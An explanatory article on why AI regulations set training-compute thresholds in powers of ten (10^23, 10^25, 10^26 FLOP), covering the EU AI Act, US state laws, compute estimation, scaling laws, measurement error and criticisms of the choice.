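# Powers of Ten in AI Policy: Why Compute Thresholds Are Set by Orders of Magnitude, and the Criticism of the Choice

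## Training compute and the thresholds written into AI rules

A compute threshold is an amount of computing above which an AI model, or the company that trains it, becomes subject to legal requirements. The thresholds apply to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Since 2024, legislators in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have put such thresholds into law. All of them are powers of ten, with 10^25 operations in the European Union and 10^26 in the three American states. Defenders think steps of ten suit a quantity that varies by many orders of magnitude. Some critics object that the figures are arbitrary, others that the power is too high or too low, and still others that regulators should measure something else.

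### Totals and speeds

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. In training, a computer repeatedly runs text or other data through the model, compares its predictions with the data and adjusts the parameters slightly. Nearly all of this work is adding and multiplying floating-point numbers, the format computers use for decimals. One such addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the abbreviation also refers to a total of them. Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training could move to other kinds of arithmetic. The American rules already cover whole-number arithmetic, since they count "integer or floating-point operations".

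The totals are written as powers of ten because they are too long to write out in full. 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros, or a hundred million billion billion. Each step in the exponent multiplies the number by ten, so 10^26 is ten times 10^25 and a thousand times 10^23. A factor of ten is also called an order of magnitude. Amounts in between take a multiplier in front, as in 3.8 × 10^25, which programmers type as 3.8e25. If software drops the superscript, 10^26 becomes 1026. A plain-text copy of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, for example, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than "1026" operations, which an AI chip can perform in a few trillionths of a second.

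FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a machine's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second. One A100 running at that rate for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Ten thousand of them would need about a year to reach 10^26 FLOP, and longer in practice, because real training runs do not keep their chips at the rated speed. A law article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled, which makes the chip's rating comparable to the car's speed.

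People confuse total operations with operations per second in print, partly because many writers use "FLOPs" for the plural and "FLOPS" for the speed. One version of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, an explainer on the European rules, describes a threshold of 10^23 as "floating point operations per second"; another version gives the correct unit. About 530 A100s running at their rated speed perform a total of 10^23 operations in a week, which is within reach of a fairly small company. If the threshold were a speed, reaching it would take some 320 million A100s running at once, and no developer would come under the rule.

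Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set thresholds of 10^26 operations for a model and 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster (Federal Register, 2023). Comparing the total with the rate requires a length of time. A cluster that actually ran at 10^20 FLOP/s would pass 10^26 operations after a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

### Estimating a total from a model's size

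Anyone who knows how large a model is and how much data went into it can estimate its training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Producing a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes roughly twice as many operations, which adds four.

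Three well-known models show the formula at work:

- GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens for release in 2020. 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.
- DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- Llama 3.1 405B, from Meta in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

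Published figures support these results. In their papers, OpenAI reported 3.14 × 10^23 operations for GPT-3 and Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3. The DeepSeek-V3 result can be checked against hardware use. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours of main training on Nvidia's H800. Dividing 3.3 × 10^24 operations by that time gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, which is around a third of the H800's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic and believable for a large run.

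DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but many of them sit in separate blocks ("experts"), and each token passes through only a few of these blocks. The formula therefore counts only the 37 billion "active" parameters, which are the ones used in the calculation for a given token. Using all 671 billion would give 6 × 10^25 operations and wrongly place the model above the European threshold.

Measured by ratio, the halfway point between two powers of ten is about 3.16 times the lower one, since 3.16 × 3.16 is roughly 10. GPT-3 is therefore almost exactly halfway between 10^23 and 10^24, DeepSeek-V3 is just past halfway between 10^24 and 10^25, and Llama 3.1 405B is a little further past halfway between 10^25 and 10^26. The Llama model used nearly four times the compute at which Europe presumes systemic risk, but well under half of what the American states require before they call a model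 "frontier". DeepSeek-V3 is below both thresholds. Any of the three estimates could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction without moving its model past a power of ten.

The formula covers pre-training, the long main run on a broad mass of data. Developers then refine the model through fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. Heim and Koessler would not count this later training towards the legal thresholds. They argue that the research relating compute to performance rests on pre-training alone, and that fine-tuning usually adds around 1 per cent to the compute used, or 14 per cent in the largest ordinary case they knew of. These figures date from 2024, and developers have since put a good deal more compute into reinforcement learning.

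Legislators have counted more than pre-training compute. A recital in the EU AI Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, and the Illinois bill adds "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" to the original run. A developer whose pre-training uses 9 × 10^25 operations may therefore still cross a 10^26 threshold. In 2024, Heim and Koessler found no standard method for measuring training compute, but they thought the exact details mattered little while the compute used in the main run was growing about fourfold a year.

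### The figures and where they apply

Biden's order was the first live example of a compute threshold, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. President Trump revoked it when he took office in January 2025. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024, and the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP still stands in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, an official text that includes amendments up to 27 July 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a second figure, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. The guidelines appeared two weeks before the obligations began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission's working paper had suggested 10^22, according to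 a comparison of the two texts in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

In the United States, these rules now come from the states. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 with a threshold of 10^26 operations, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) originally used quite different definitions, but an amendment that became law in March 2026 brought it into line with California's act, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* calls the scope of the two statutes largely identical. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of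 the duties start a year later, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

All three states define a frontier model by the same threshold of 10^26 operations, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory template, and Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, thinks the laws look intentionally coordinated. John Bailey's comparison of the three statutes for the American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), finds that all three center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey supports mandatory transparency as a starting point, arguing that the technology changes faster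 than prescriptive rules can.

Federal law currently sets no compute threshold. A recent executive order from the Trump administration set up a voluntary regime for frontier models and, according to Mondaq, let the director of the National Security Agency decide the amount of compute. Tam reports in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that several bills in Congress would create mandatory duties, but none has become law. The federal cutoff of 10^25 FLOPs discussed in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) is also only a proposal.

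| Rule | Threshold | What it applies to, and the main duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | More than 10^26 operations | Any model: report to the federal government on training, security and test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| Same order | More than 10^23 operations | Models trained mainly on biological sequence data: the same reports | Revoked January 2025 |
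| Same order | 10^20 operations per second | Computing clusters: report their existence, location and total computing power | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP | General-purpose models: presumption of systemic risk, with duties to notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents and secure the model | In force; duties apply since 2 August 2025 |
| European Commission guidelines (2025) | More than 10^23 FLOP | Models that generate language, or images or video from text: indication that the model is general-purpose, with documentation and copyright duties | In use; guidance on the Act, with no binding force of its own |
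| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Frontier developers: transparency reports and incident reports; large ones also publish a safety framework | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Frontier developers: similar duties to California's | Enacted; takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Frontier developers: similar duties; large ones also need a yearly independent audit | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |

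### What crossing a threshold does in law

The legal effect of a compute threshold depends on the rule that uses it. In Executive Order 14110, 10^26 operations triggered reporting. A company training a model above that threshold had to notify the government of its training plans, describe how it protected the model's weights (its parameters) and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The order did not classify the model as dangerous. Its powers of ten were provisional and applied until the Secretary of Commerce wrote proper technical conditions.

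For clusters, owning the machines triggered the duty, even if nobody trained a model on them. The order counted only machines in a single data centre, connected at more than 100 gigabits per second, and used their theoretical maximum speed. About 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips have a combined theoretical maximum of 10^20 FLOP/s. Another provision combined total operations with computing speed. It directed the Commerce Department to draft rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers' large training runs. In the interim, a run counted as large if it used more than 10^26 operations on a cluster that met the speed condition.

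European law uses 10^25 operations as a rebuttable presumption, so the threshold mostly determines who has to make the first argument. A general-purpose model is classified as having "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities". Because capabilities are hard to establish, Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them until somebody shows otherwise. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a provider above the threshold may contest the classification but has to present arguments about that particular model. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on other criteria, which are listed in an annex to the Act.

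The 10^23 figure in the guidelines is even less decisive, because it is only part of the test. Under the European Commission's test, a model must also be able to generate language, or images or video from text. artificialintelligenceact.eu's overview adds that a model built only for transcription or weather forecasting doesn't qualify, however much compute it used. The overview also suggests that a model of about a billion parameters would typically meet the threshold if its dataset is substantial. By the 6ND formula, such a model would need some 17 trillion tokens, more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, so "typically" seems too strong. GPT-3 easily exceeds the threshold, at three times the figure. Some commentators confuse the two European thresholds. Mondaq, for example, gives 10^25 as the threshold for a general-purpose model, but that threshold is 10^23, and 10^25 marks the systemic-risk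 class.

In the three American states, the threshold is part of the definition that decides who comes under the law. A frontier model is a foundation model (one with broad training data and a wide range of uses) trained with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has started to, so duties can begin before the training run ends. "Large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have the most duties. The Illinois definitions contain no presumption that a developer could rebut and no power to designate a model below the threshold. A harmless foundation model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations is therefore covered, while a highly capable one trained with 9 × 10^25 is not. This gives certainty, at least on paper, but Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice,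 still list which companies should be subject to such rules among the design choices that California faces.

A threshold could also serve as a cap, an amount of compute that nobody may exceed. Some advocates want one. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposed a limit of 10^27 FLOP on training. None of the rules in the table sets such a cap. A developer who passes 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP must complete paperwork and testing, and in some places an audit, but may continue training. Illinois comes closest to a prohibition. Under the bill's engrossed text (the version incorporating the chamber's amendments), from 2027 no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a current disclosure statement and paying a fee. Heim and Koessler would be wary of going much further based on compute alone. They accept precautionary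 measures above a threshold if regulators can lift them when they prove unnecessary, but they want the final choice of safeguards to be based on evaluations of the model itself.

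## The case for setting thresholds in powers of ten

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly argue that compute is the right thing to measure, and take the powers of ten for granted. Heim and Koessler, for instance, sorted models into three tiers in mid-2024: 10^24 to 10^25 operations for models below the frontier, 10^25 to 10^26 for models at the frontier, and 10^26 to 10^27 for models beyond any yet trained. Each tier spans a factor of ten, and they don't explain why they chose that width.

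The case for powers of ten therefore has to come partly from what these authors argue and partly from facts they report for other purposes. Heim and Koessler argue that a threshold only has to work as a filter. So do Matteo Pistillo, Suzanne Van Arsdale, Lennart Heim and Christoph Winter in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, and so does Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay published the month after California's governor vetoed SB 1047. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (2025), which Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues wrote as outside experts for the European Commission's research centre, argues explicitly from rough measurement. Heim co-wrote three of these four works, so they are less independent than they may appear. This section reconstructs two more arguments, from scaling laws and from the spread of models.

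### Returns to compute depend on ratios

Language models learn to predict the next token of a text, and a number called the loss scores the predictions. The lower the loss, the more probability the model assigned to the tokens that really came next. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the loss falls as training compute grows. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early one in 2020, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that when a developer divides the compute well between model size and data, the loss falls as a small power of the compute C:

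loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11 per cent. Doubling compute cuts the loss by about 3 per cent. These percentages are the same at any starting point. Going from 10^22 to 10^23 operations cuts the loss by the same percentage as going from 10^25 to 10^26, although the second step takes a thousand times as many extra operations.

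Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the picture in 2022, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Their formula has a floor, because some of the next token is unpredictable however good the model is:

loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the floor, and the two fractions are the reducible part of the loss. If a developer splits a budget of C = 6ND between N and D in the best proportion, both fractions shrink as C^(−0.154), where the exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 divided by 0.34 + 0.28. Ten times the compute then cuts the reducible part by about 30 per cent, and twice the compute cuts it by about 10 per cent. Putting four powers of ten into the formula gives these values:

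| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 0.315 | 2.005 |
| 10^24 | 0.221 | 1.911 |
| 10^25 | 0.155 | 1.845 |
| 10^26 | 0.109 | 1.799 |

In this table, adding a fixed number of operations reduces loss much less for a large run than for a small one. Adding 9 × 10^24 operations to a run of 10^24 makes it ten times as large and removes 30 per cent of the reducible loss. Adding the same amount to a run of 10^26 removes a little over 1 per cent. A rule with evenly spaced tiers at 10^25, 2 × 10^25, 3 × 10^25 and so on would therefore separate models that differ noticeably at the lowest tiers but hardly at all near 10^26. Tiers at equal ratios avoid this because each step removes the same percentage of the reducible loss, although the absolute reduction still shrinks with each further factor of ten, from 0.094 to 0.066 to 0.046.

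The argument for spacing thresholds by powers of ten is that a doubling of compute is a small change. By the estimates Pistillo and colleagues cite, better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute roughly every nine months. GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations, used nearly 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, a step of almost two powers of ten. If a legislator wants tiers that correspond to recognisably different models, a factor of ten is at least the right sort of size. Heim and Koessler, and Pistillo and colleagues, cite scaling laws to show that compute is worth measuring, but neither paper draws a conclusion from them about spacing, and the laws would also support steps of two or three.

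Regulators, however, are concerned with risk, which is only indirectly related to loss. Heim and Koessler argue that compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but they call compute a very crude proxy for risk because each correlation is imperfect. On some tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, at least until developers scaled them further. On others, performance has jumped, or appeared to jump because of how it was scored, while loss improved steadily.

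A gradual improvement in skill can produce a jump in scores when a task counts as solved only if every step is right. Suppose a task has twenty steps. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time solves the task about 12 per cent of the time. At 97 per cent per step it succeeds 54 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent it succeeds 82 per cent of the time. Somebody worried about a model that can complete a cyberattack cares about the success rate on the whole task.

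The link between capability and risk is even looser. Heim and Koessler note that risk also depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, how many people want to do harm and have the means, and how well a society copes with attacks and failures. None of these factors follows a power law in training compute. They admit that the link between compute and risk is the most important part of their case and perhaps the most controversial, and they cite Sara Hooker's 2024 critique as an example.

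If a dangerous ability appears at a particular amount of compute, that amount need not be a power of ten. It could as easily be 4 × 10^25 as 10^26. A defender can reply that nobody knows the amount, and that the uncertainty spans a factor of ten or more. That is a fair reason to avoid a precise threshold, but a weak reason to prefer one rough figure to another.

The laws may no longer fully describe how developers train frontier models. The relation between pre-training compute and loss has held up. Erben and colleagues reproduce a chart of 231 language models on which larger runs reach lower loss, but they also say that the correlation between pre-training compute and capabilities has weakened. Some models, such as OpenAI's o1, do much of their reasoning with extra computation at the time of use, and developers now put more work into the stages after pre-training. DeepSeek used roughly 20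 per cent of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training, and Erben and colleagues think this produced a disproportionate share of the improvement. They warn that this is a single case, and say they would probably not have expected it a year earlier.

There is similar evidence from small models. Models had previously needed about 34 billion parameters to correctly answer 80 per cent of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Erben and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on good synthetic data raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45 to 68 per cent, using about 2 per cent as much compute as its original training. But they think small models lack the flexibility of large ones across subjects, and that a large pre-training run is still needed for the best results. They still consider compute the best proxy available before a model is in use.

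In 2024 Heim and Koessler expected any shift towards post-training to be gradual, but it seems to have come fairly quickly. This affects the argument from ratios, because the scaling laws of Kaplan and Hoffmann relate loss to pre-training compute, while the European and Illinois rules also count later training. The mismatch didn't matter when post-training was 1 per cent of the compute, but once it is a fifth or more, the figure of 30 per cent per power of ten applies to only part of the compute that the rules count.

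### Models differ by many orders of magnitude

Erben and colleagues put the growth in training compute over the past decade at eight orders of magnitude. On a one-metre ruler running from zero to 10^26 operations, Llama 3.1 405B would sit at 38 centimetres, GPT-4 at 21 centimetres, DeepSeek-V3 at a little over 3 centimetres, GPT-3 at 3 millimetres, and the European Commission's 10^23 mark at 1 millimetre. Almost every model trained before 2020 would fall within the thickness of the ruler's first line.

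On a one-metre logarithmic ruler running from 10^18 to 10^26, each power of ten takes up the same length, 12.5 centimetres. GPT-3 is at 69 centimetres, DeepSeek-V3 at 81, GPT-4 at 92 and Llama 3.1 405B at 95, so the models and the distances between them are easy to see. Heim and Koessler draw their charts on this kind of scale, as does nearly everyone who plots training compute. They don't offer it as an argument about law, but a gridline on such a chart could easily end up as a figure in a statute.

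Training compute varies widely even among models of similar size. To choose its threshold for general-purpose models, the European Commission looked at eight widely used models with roughly a billion parameters (the actual range was 600 million to 3.8 billion). Their training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, a factor of almost nine. The model with the most parameters used the least compute because its developer trained it on fewer tokens. The geometric mean of the group is about 1.8 × 10^23, and the nearest power of ten is 10^23. The Commission had first suggested 10^22, which is less than a seventh of the lowest figure among the eight.

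Rounding to 10^23 affected which models the threshold covered. Seven of the eight models are at or above that figure. A threshold of 2 × 10^23, which is slightly closer to the middle of the group, would have left out six of them. If the aim was to cover models of this kind, that aim justifies the lower figure, and its roundness is only a convenience.

A more general weakness is that the eight orders of magnitude cover all models, while a frontier threshold has to distinguish among the few at the top. In 2024 Heim and Koessler placed the whole frontier within one order of magnitude. Transformer says that GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.0 and Llama 3.1 had similar capabilities and similar training compute. The linear ruler is more useful for models this close together. It puts GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B 17 centimetres apart, while the logarithmic ruler puts them 3 centimetres apart.

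The wide spread in models' training compute is a good reason to set thresholds on a logarithmic scale, but such a scale doesn't require whole powers of ten, and legislators and officials have drawn finer lines. The final version of SB 1047 had a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning. A developer who used at least that much compute to fine-tune someone else's covered model, at a cost above $10 million, would have produced a new covered model. The Commission's guidelines have a similar rule for companies that modify a general-purpose model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that such a company may become a provider in its own right if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. A factor of three, up or down, is about half a power of ten (0.48).

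### Nobody can measure training compute precisely

A threshold finer than the measurement would be pointless, and the measurement is rough. The European Commission describes two ways of doing it. One counts operations from the architecture, usually with the 6ND formula. The other works from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the rate in the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is the share of that rate the chips reach in use. They fall short of the peak because they spend part of the time waiting for data or for one another. For large language models, utilisation is typically between 20 and 60 per cent, according to Erben and colleagues.

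One of the Commission's own examples shows how much depends on that last number. Its Model B, an image generator, took 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. The Commission assumed a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and a utilisation of 50 per cent:

200,000 × 3,600 × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23

That is just above the threshold for general-purpose models. At a utilisation of 30 per cent, which is also ordinary, the total is 6.5 × 10^22, which is below it. An outsider working from a model card has to guess the true rate, which the developer would know.

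Counting from the architecture requires the number of parameters and tokens, which companies often keep secret, and the short formula leaves out the work that grows with the length of the text a model handles at once. That omission is usually small. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare 3.8 × 10^25 operations from the short formula with 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. A provider can also make this estimate before training starts. The hardware method counts everything that runs on the chips, including techniques missing from the formula, but it does not show what each operation was for. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it reveals less about how a company trains its models, though they would still have providers report both figures.

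One study compared the two methods on 23 models and found that their estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. It cites earlier work that put the largest difference at a factor of two, but the standard deviation suggests that some pairs differ by more. The study proposes using the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two estimates' product. When the estimates are a factor of 1.4 apart, the geometric mean is within a factor of about 1.2 of both.

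The Commission's guidelines set a tolerance. Providers may use any method that is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure they report, and they must document their assumptions. On a logarithmic scale an error of 30 per cent upwards is 0.11 of an order of magnitude, because log10(1.3) is 0.11. Downwards it is 0.15. The other errors convert in the same way:

| Source of the difference | Factor | Orders of magnitude |
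|---|---|---|
| Short formula against detailed count, Llama 3.1 405B | 1.07 | 0.03 |
| Commission's tolerance, true figure higher than reported | 1.3 | 0.11 |
| Commission's tolerance, true figure lower than reported | 0.7 | −0.15 |
| Two methods, average difference | 1.4 | 0.15 |
| Two methods, largest difference in earlier work | 2 | 0.30 |
| Peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic used in place of 16-bit | 2 | 0.30 |
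| Utilisation unknown between 20 and 60 per cent | 3 | 0.48 |

Erben and colleagues argue that even a large overestimate of compute matters little, because thresholds work on the scale of orders of magnitude. Their example is an overestimate that turns a run of 2 × 10^25 into one of 4 × 10^25. They call this a 200 per cent overestimate, but it is 100 per cent. A 200 per cent overestimate would give 6 × 10^25, which is still within the same power of ten. Growth in compute also soon exceeds such errors. At the fourfold yearly rate that Heim and Koessler reported, a 30 per cent error equals a little over two months of growth in the largest runs, and a factor-of-two error equals six months.

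### What goes into the total

Estimates of a model's compute also differ because people disagree about what to count, most clearly in the case of post-training. Heim and Koessler would leave it out, partly because companies that build on a model may fine-tune it repeatedly, and each round would require a new measurement. The European Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues take a middle position, in which anything that updates the model's parameters counts, but providers need not track techniques that together make up less than 20 per cent of the total. For a model with a post-training share like that of DeepSeek's R1, including post-training raises the total by a quarter, or about 0.1 of an order of magnitude.

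Synthetic data, which is text or other material that a model generates to train itself or another model, can make a much larger difference. The Commission counts the compute used to produce it unless the data is publicly accessible. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Erben and colleagues would prefer to exclude synthetic data that any other developer could reuse, just as the effort of writing books is excluded, though they acknowledge that the AI Act's recital supports counting it. They would count synthetic data that depends on the state of the model being trained.

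Whether a compute total includes the work of generating training data can change it by orders of magnitude. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, learned by playing against itself. Choosing each move by search took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, and training on the move afterwards took about 10^11. Counting both makes the total more than 500 times larger than counting training alone, a difference of 2.7 orders of magnitude. AlphaGo Zero was not a general-purpose model, and no threshold would have applied to it. But in reinforcement learning for language models, the model also generates many attempts and then learns from them, so the choice of what to count could matter a good deal as developers do more of it.

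There is less disagreement about discarded runs. Developers train many trial models before the final one, and both the Commission and Erben and colleagues exclude these, reasoning that the experiments teach the researchers but do not go into the model itself. This is slightly odd given that the rule on synthetic data counts discarded samples. The Commission also excludes safety testing, training the "reward models" that score a model's answers, and training a larger parent model from which a smaller one learns by imitation.

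Low-precision arithmetic raises a different problem. Chips can store numbers in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and each halving roughly doubles the operations they perform per second. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision. This rule is easy to apply and does little harm at ordinary precisions. Erben and colleagues report that, for the same number of operations, a model trained in 32 bits is only marginally better than one trained in 16. More radical designs replace most multiplications with additions of very small numbers. For one of these, BitNet, Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula might fall to 0.16, which would lower the total by a factor of almost 40. But they calculate this figure by dividing by the energy saved, and using less energy per operation doesn't reduce the number of operations. The true reduction in the count is probably much smaller.

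When a developer combines models, the choice of counting rule can change the compute total by a power of ten. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 operations each and joins them into a mixture of experts. The Commission says to include the compute used to train all the combined parameters, which gives 10^26. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest of the ten amounts, which gives 10^25, because joining ten models doesn't make the result ten times as capable. They admit that a developer could use their rule to hide compute, but say there is no sign yet of anyone doing so.

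These disputes show that the total is less certain than a 30 per cent tolerance implies, which helps the argument for coarse thresholds. But the very large discrepancies come from differing definitions, which a regulator can settle in writing, as the Commission mostly has. Once the definition is agreed, the remaining error in estimating the total is around a factor of two.

An uncertainty of a factor of two justifies rounding to the nearest factor of two, but not to the nearest factor of ten. With a tolerance of 30 per cent either way, two reported figures can't refer to the same true amount if one is more than 1.86 times the other (1.3 divided by 0.7). That leaves room for three distinguishable steps within every power of ten. Measurement error also gives little guidance on where to put a single threshold. If the threshold is 10^25, a reported total leaves real doubt when it lies between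 about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25. If the threshold is 3 × 10^25, the doubtful range is 2.3 to 4.3 × 10^25, which is the same width in proportion, so the rounder number is no easier to measure against.

Heim and Koessler describe one uncertainty that is about as large as a power of ten. Developers keep finding better ways to improve models after pre-training, and the gains have been equivalent to 5 to 20 times as much training compute. Pistillo and colleagues put the range at 5 to 30. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators might add a safety buffer of about an order of magnitude to allow for future improvements. This uncertainty is about what a given amount of compute can produce rather than how accurately compute is measured. It is the best support in their work for thinking in steps as large as ten. Strictly, though, it is a reason to set a threshold lower, not to set it at a power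 of ten, since dividing an unround figure by ten leaves it unround.

### A filter only has to spare most developers cheaply

These authors' main argument is that a compute threshold doesn't have to be right about any particular model. Heim and Koessler want it to serve as an initial filter. The company and the regulator would look more closely at models above it, through notification, evaluations and risk assessments, and the safeguards would depend on the results. Pistillo and colleagues also call the threshold a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny. Erben and colleagues think it works best when it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

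A threshold needs a measure that is inexpensive to obtain and available early, and training compute is both. Large training runs are expensive, so companies plan them carefully and can estimate the total compute before they start. A cloud provider could check the figure from its usage records without seeing the data or the design of the model. Compute thresholds are also hard to game, because using less compute with the same methods generally produces a weaker model, whereas a developer could avoid a threshold based on a benchmark score by deliberately making the model do badly on the benchmark.

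The cost of a training run also rises with compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, assuming a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100 chip, which they call rather optimistic. Their figures imply that the chips run at about 70 per cent of peak speed. At 40 per cent, the middle of the range that Erben and colleagues give, 10^26 operations would cost about $126 million. At either speed, each power of ten multiplies the cost by ten, and developers' wealth also differs by orders of magnitude. A tenfold step separates a company that can spend $7 million on a run from one that can spend $70 million, a meaningful difference when the purpose is to leave small companies alone.

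Transformer argues this point most forcefully. It says that regulating models by their actual capabilities, as critics propose, would require testing every new model for dangerous capabilities, because there would be no other way to know which models have them. That would mean thousands of evaluations of models that foreseeably pose no such risk, and only the largest companies could afford them. Other possible filters, such as the number of users or a model's demonstrated impact, come too late because nobody can measure them until the model is in use. The essay concedes that compute thresholds do nothing about harms such as sexual deepfakes or racial bias, but does not count this against them, because other rules can address those harms.

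The essay also contains an argument that could justify a round number, though it doesn't use the argument that way. According to the essay, frontier models come in waves, with several companies reaching similar capabilities at similar compute. A regulator could put the threshold in the gap between GPT-4 and its expected successor, test any model that crosses it, and raise it if the tests find nothing. If the gap is empty, any threshold inside it selects the same models, so the regulator may as well choose the number that is easiest to write. For GPT-4 that would have been 10^26, about five times its estimated compute. This works only while the gap stays empty, which is unlikely to be long as more developers train models at more sizes. Llama 3.1 405B was already in the gap when the essay appeared.

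Reasoning models are a harder problem for the filter. Transformer acknowledges that models like o1 may fall under a threshold that counts only training compute, and suggests also counting reinforcement learning or even the compute used when a model is running. Another option is to cover any model that matches the capabilities of those above the threshold, as some versions of SB 1047 did. The essay calls this "a bit of a fudge". It also undermines the argument for the filter, because finding out whether a model matches those capabilities requires the kind of testing the filter was supposed to avoid.

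A crude filter is acceptable only if the duties it triggers are light. Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder the proxy, the less costly and less final those duties should be, and that stricter duties call for a higher threshold. Executive Order 14110 fits this principle because it mostly required reports. The newer laws require more, up to yearly audits in Illinois. As the duties grow, it matters more if a threshold is off by a factor of three. The right to contest the classification reduces this problem in Europe, as does the revenue condition in the American states. But sparing small developers was one of the main purposes of the compute threshold, and it now depends in large part on the revenue condition.

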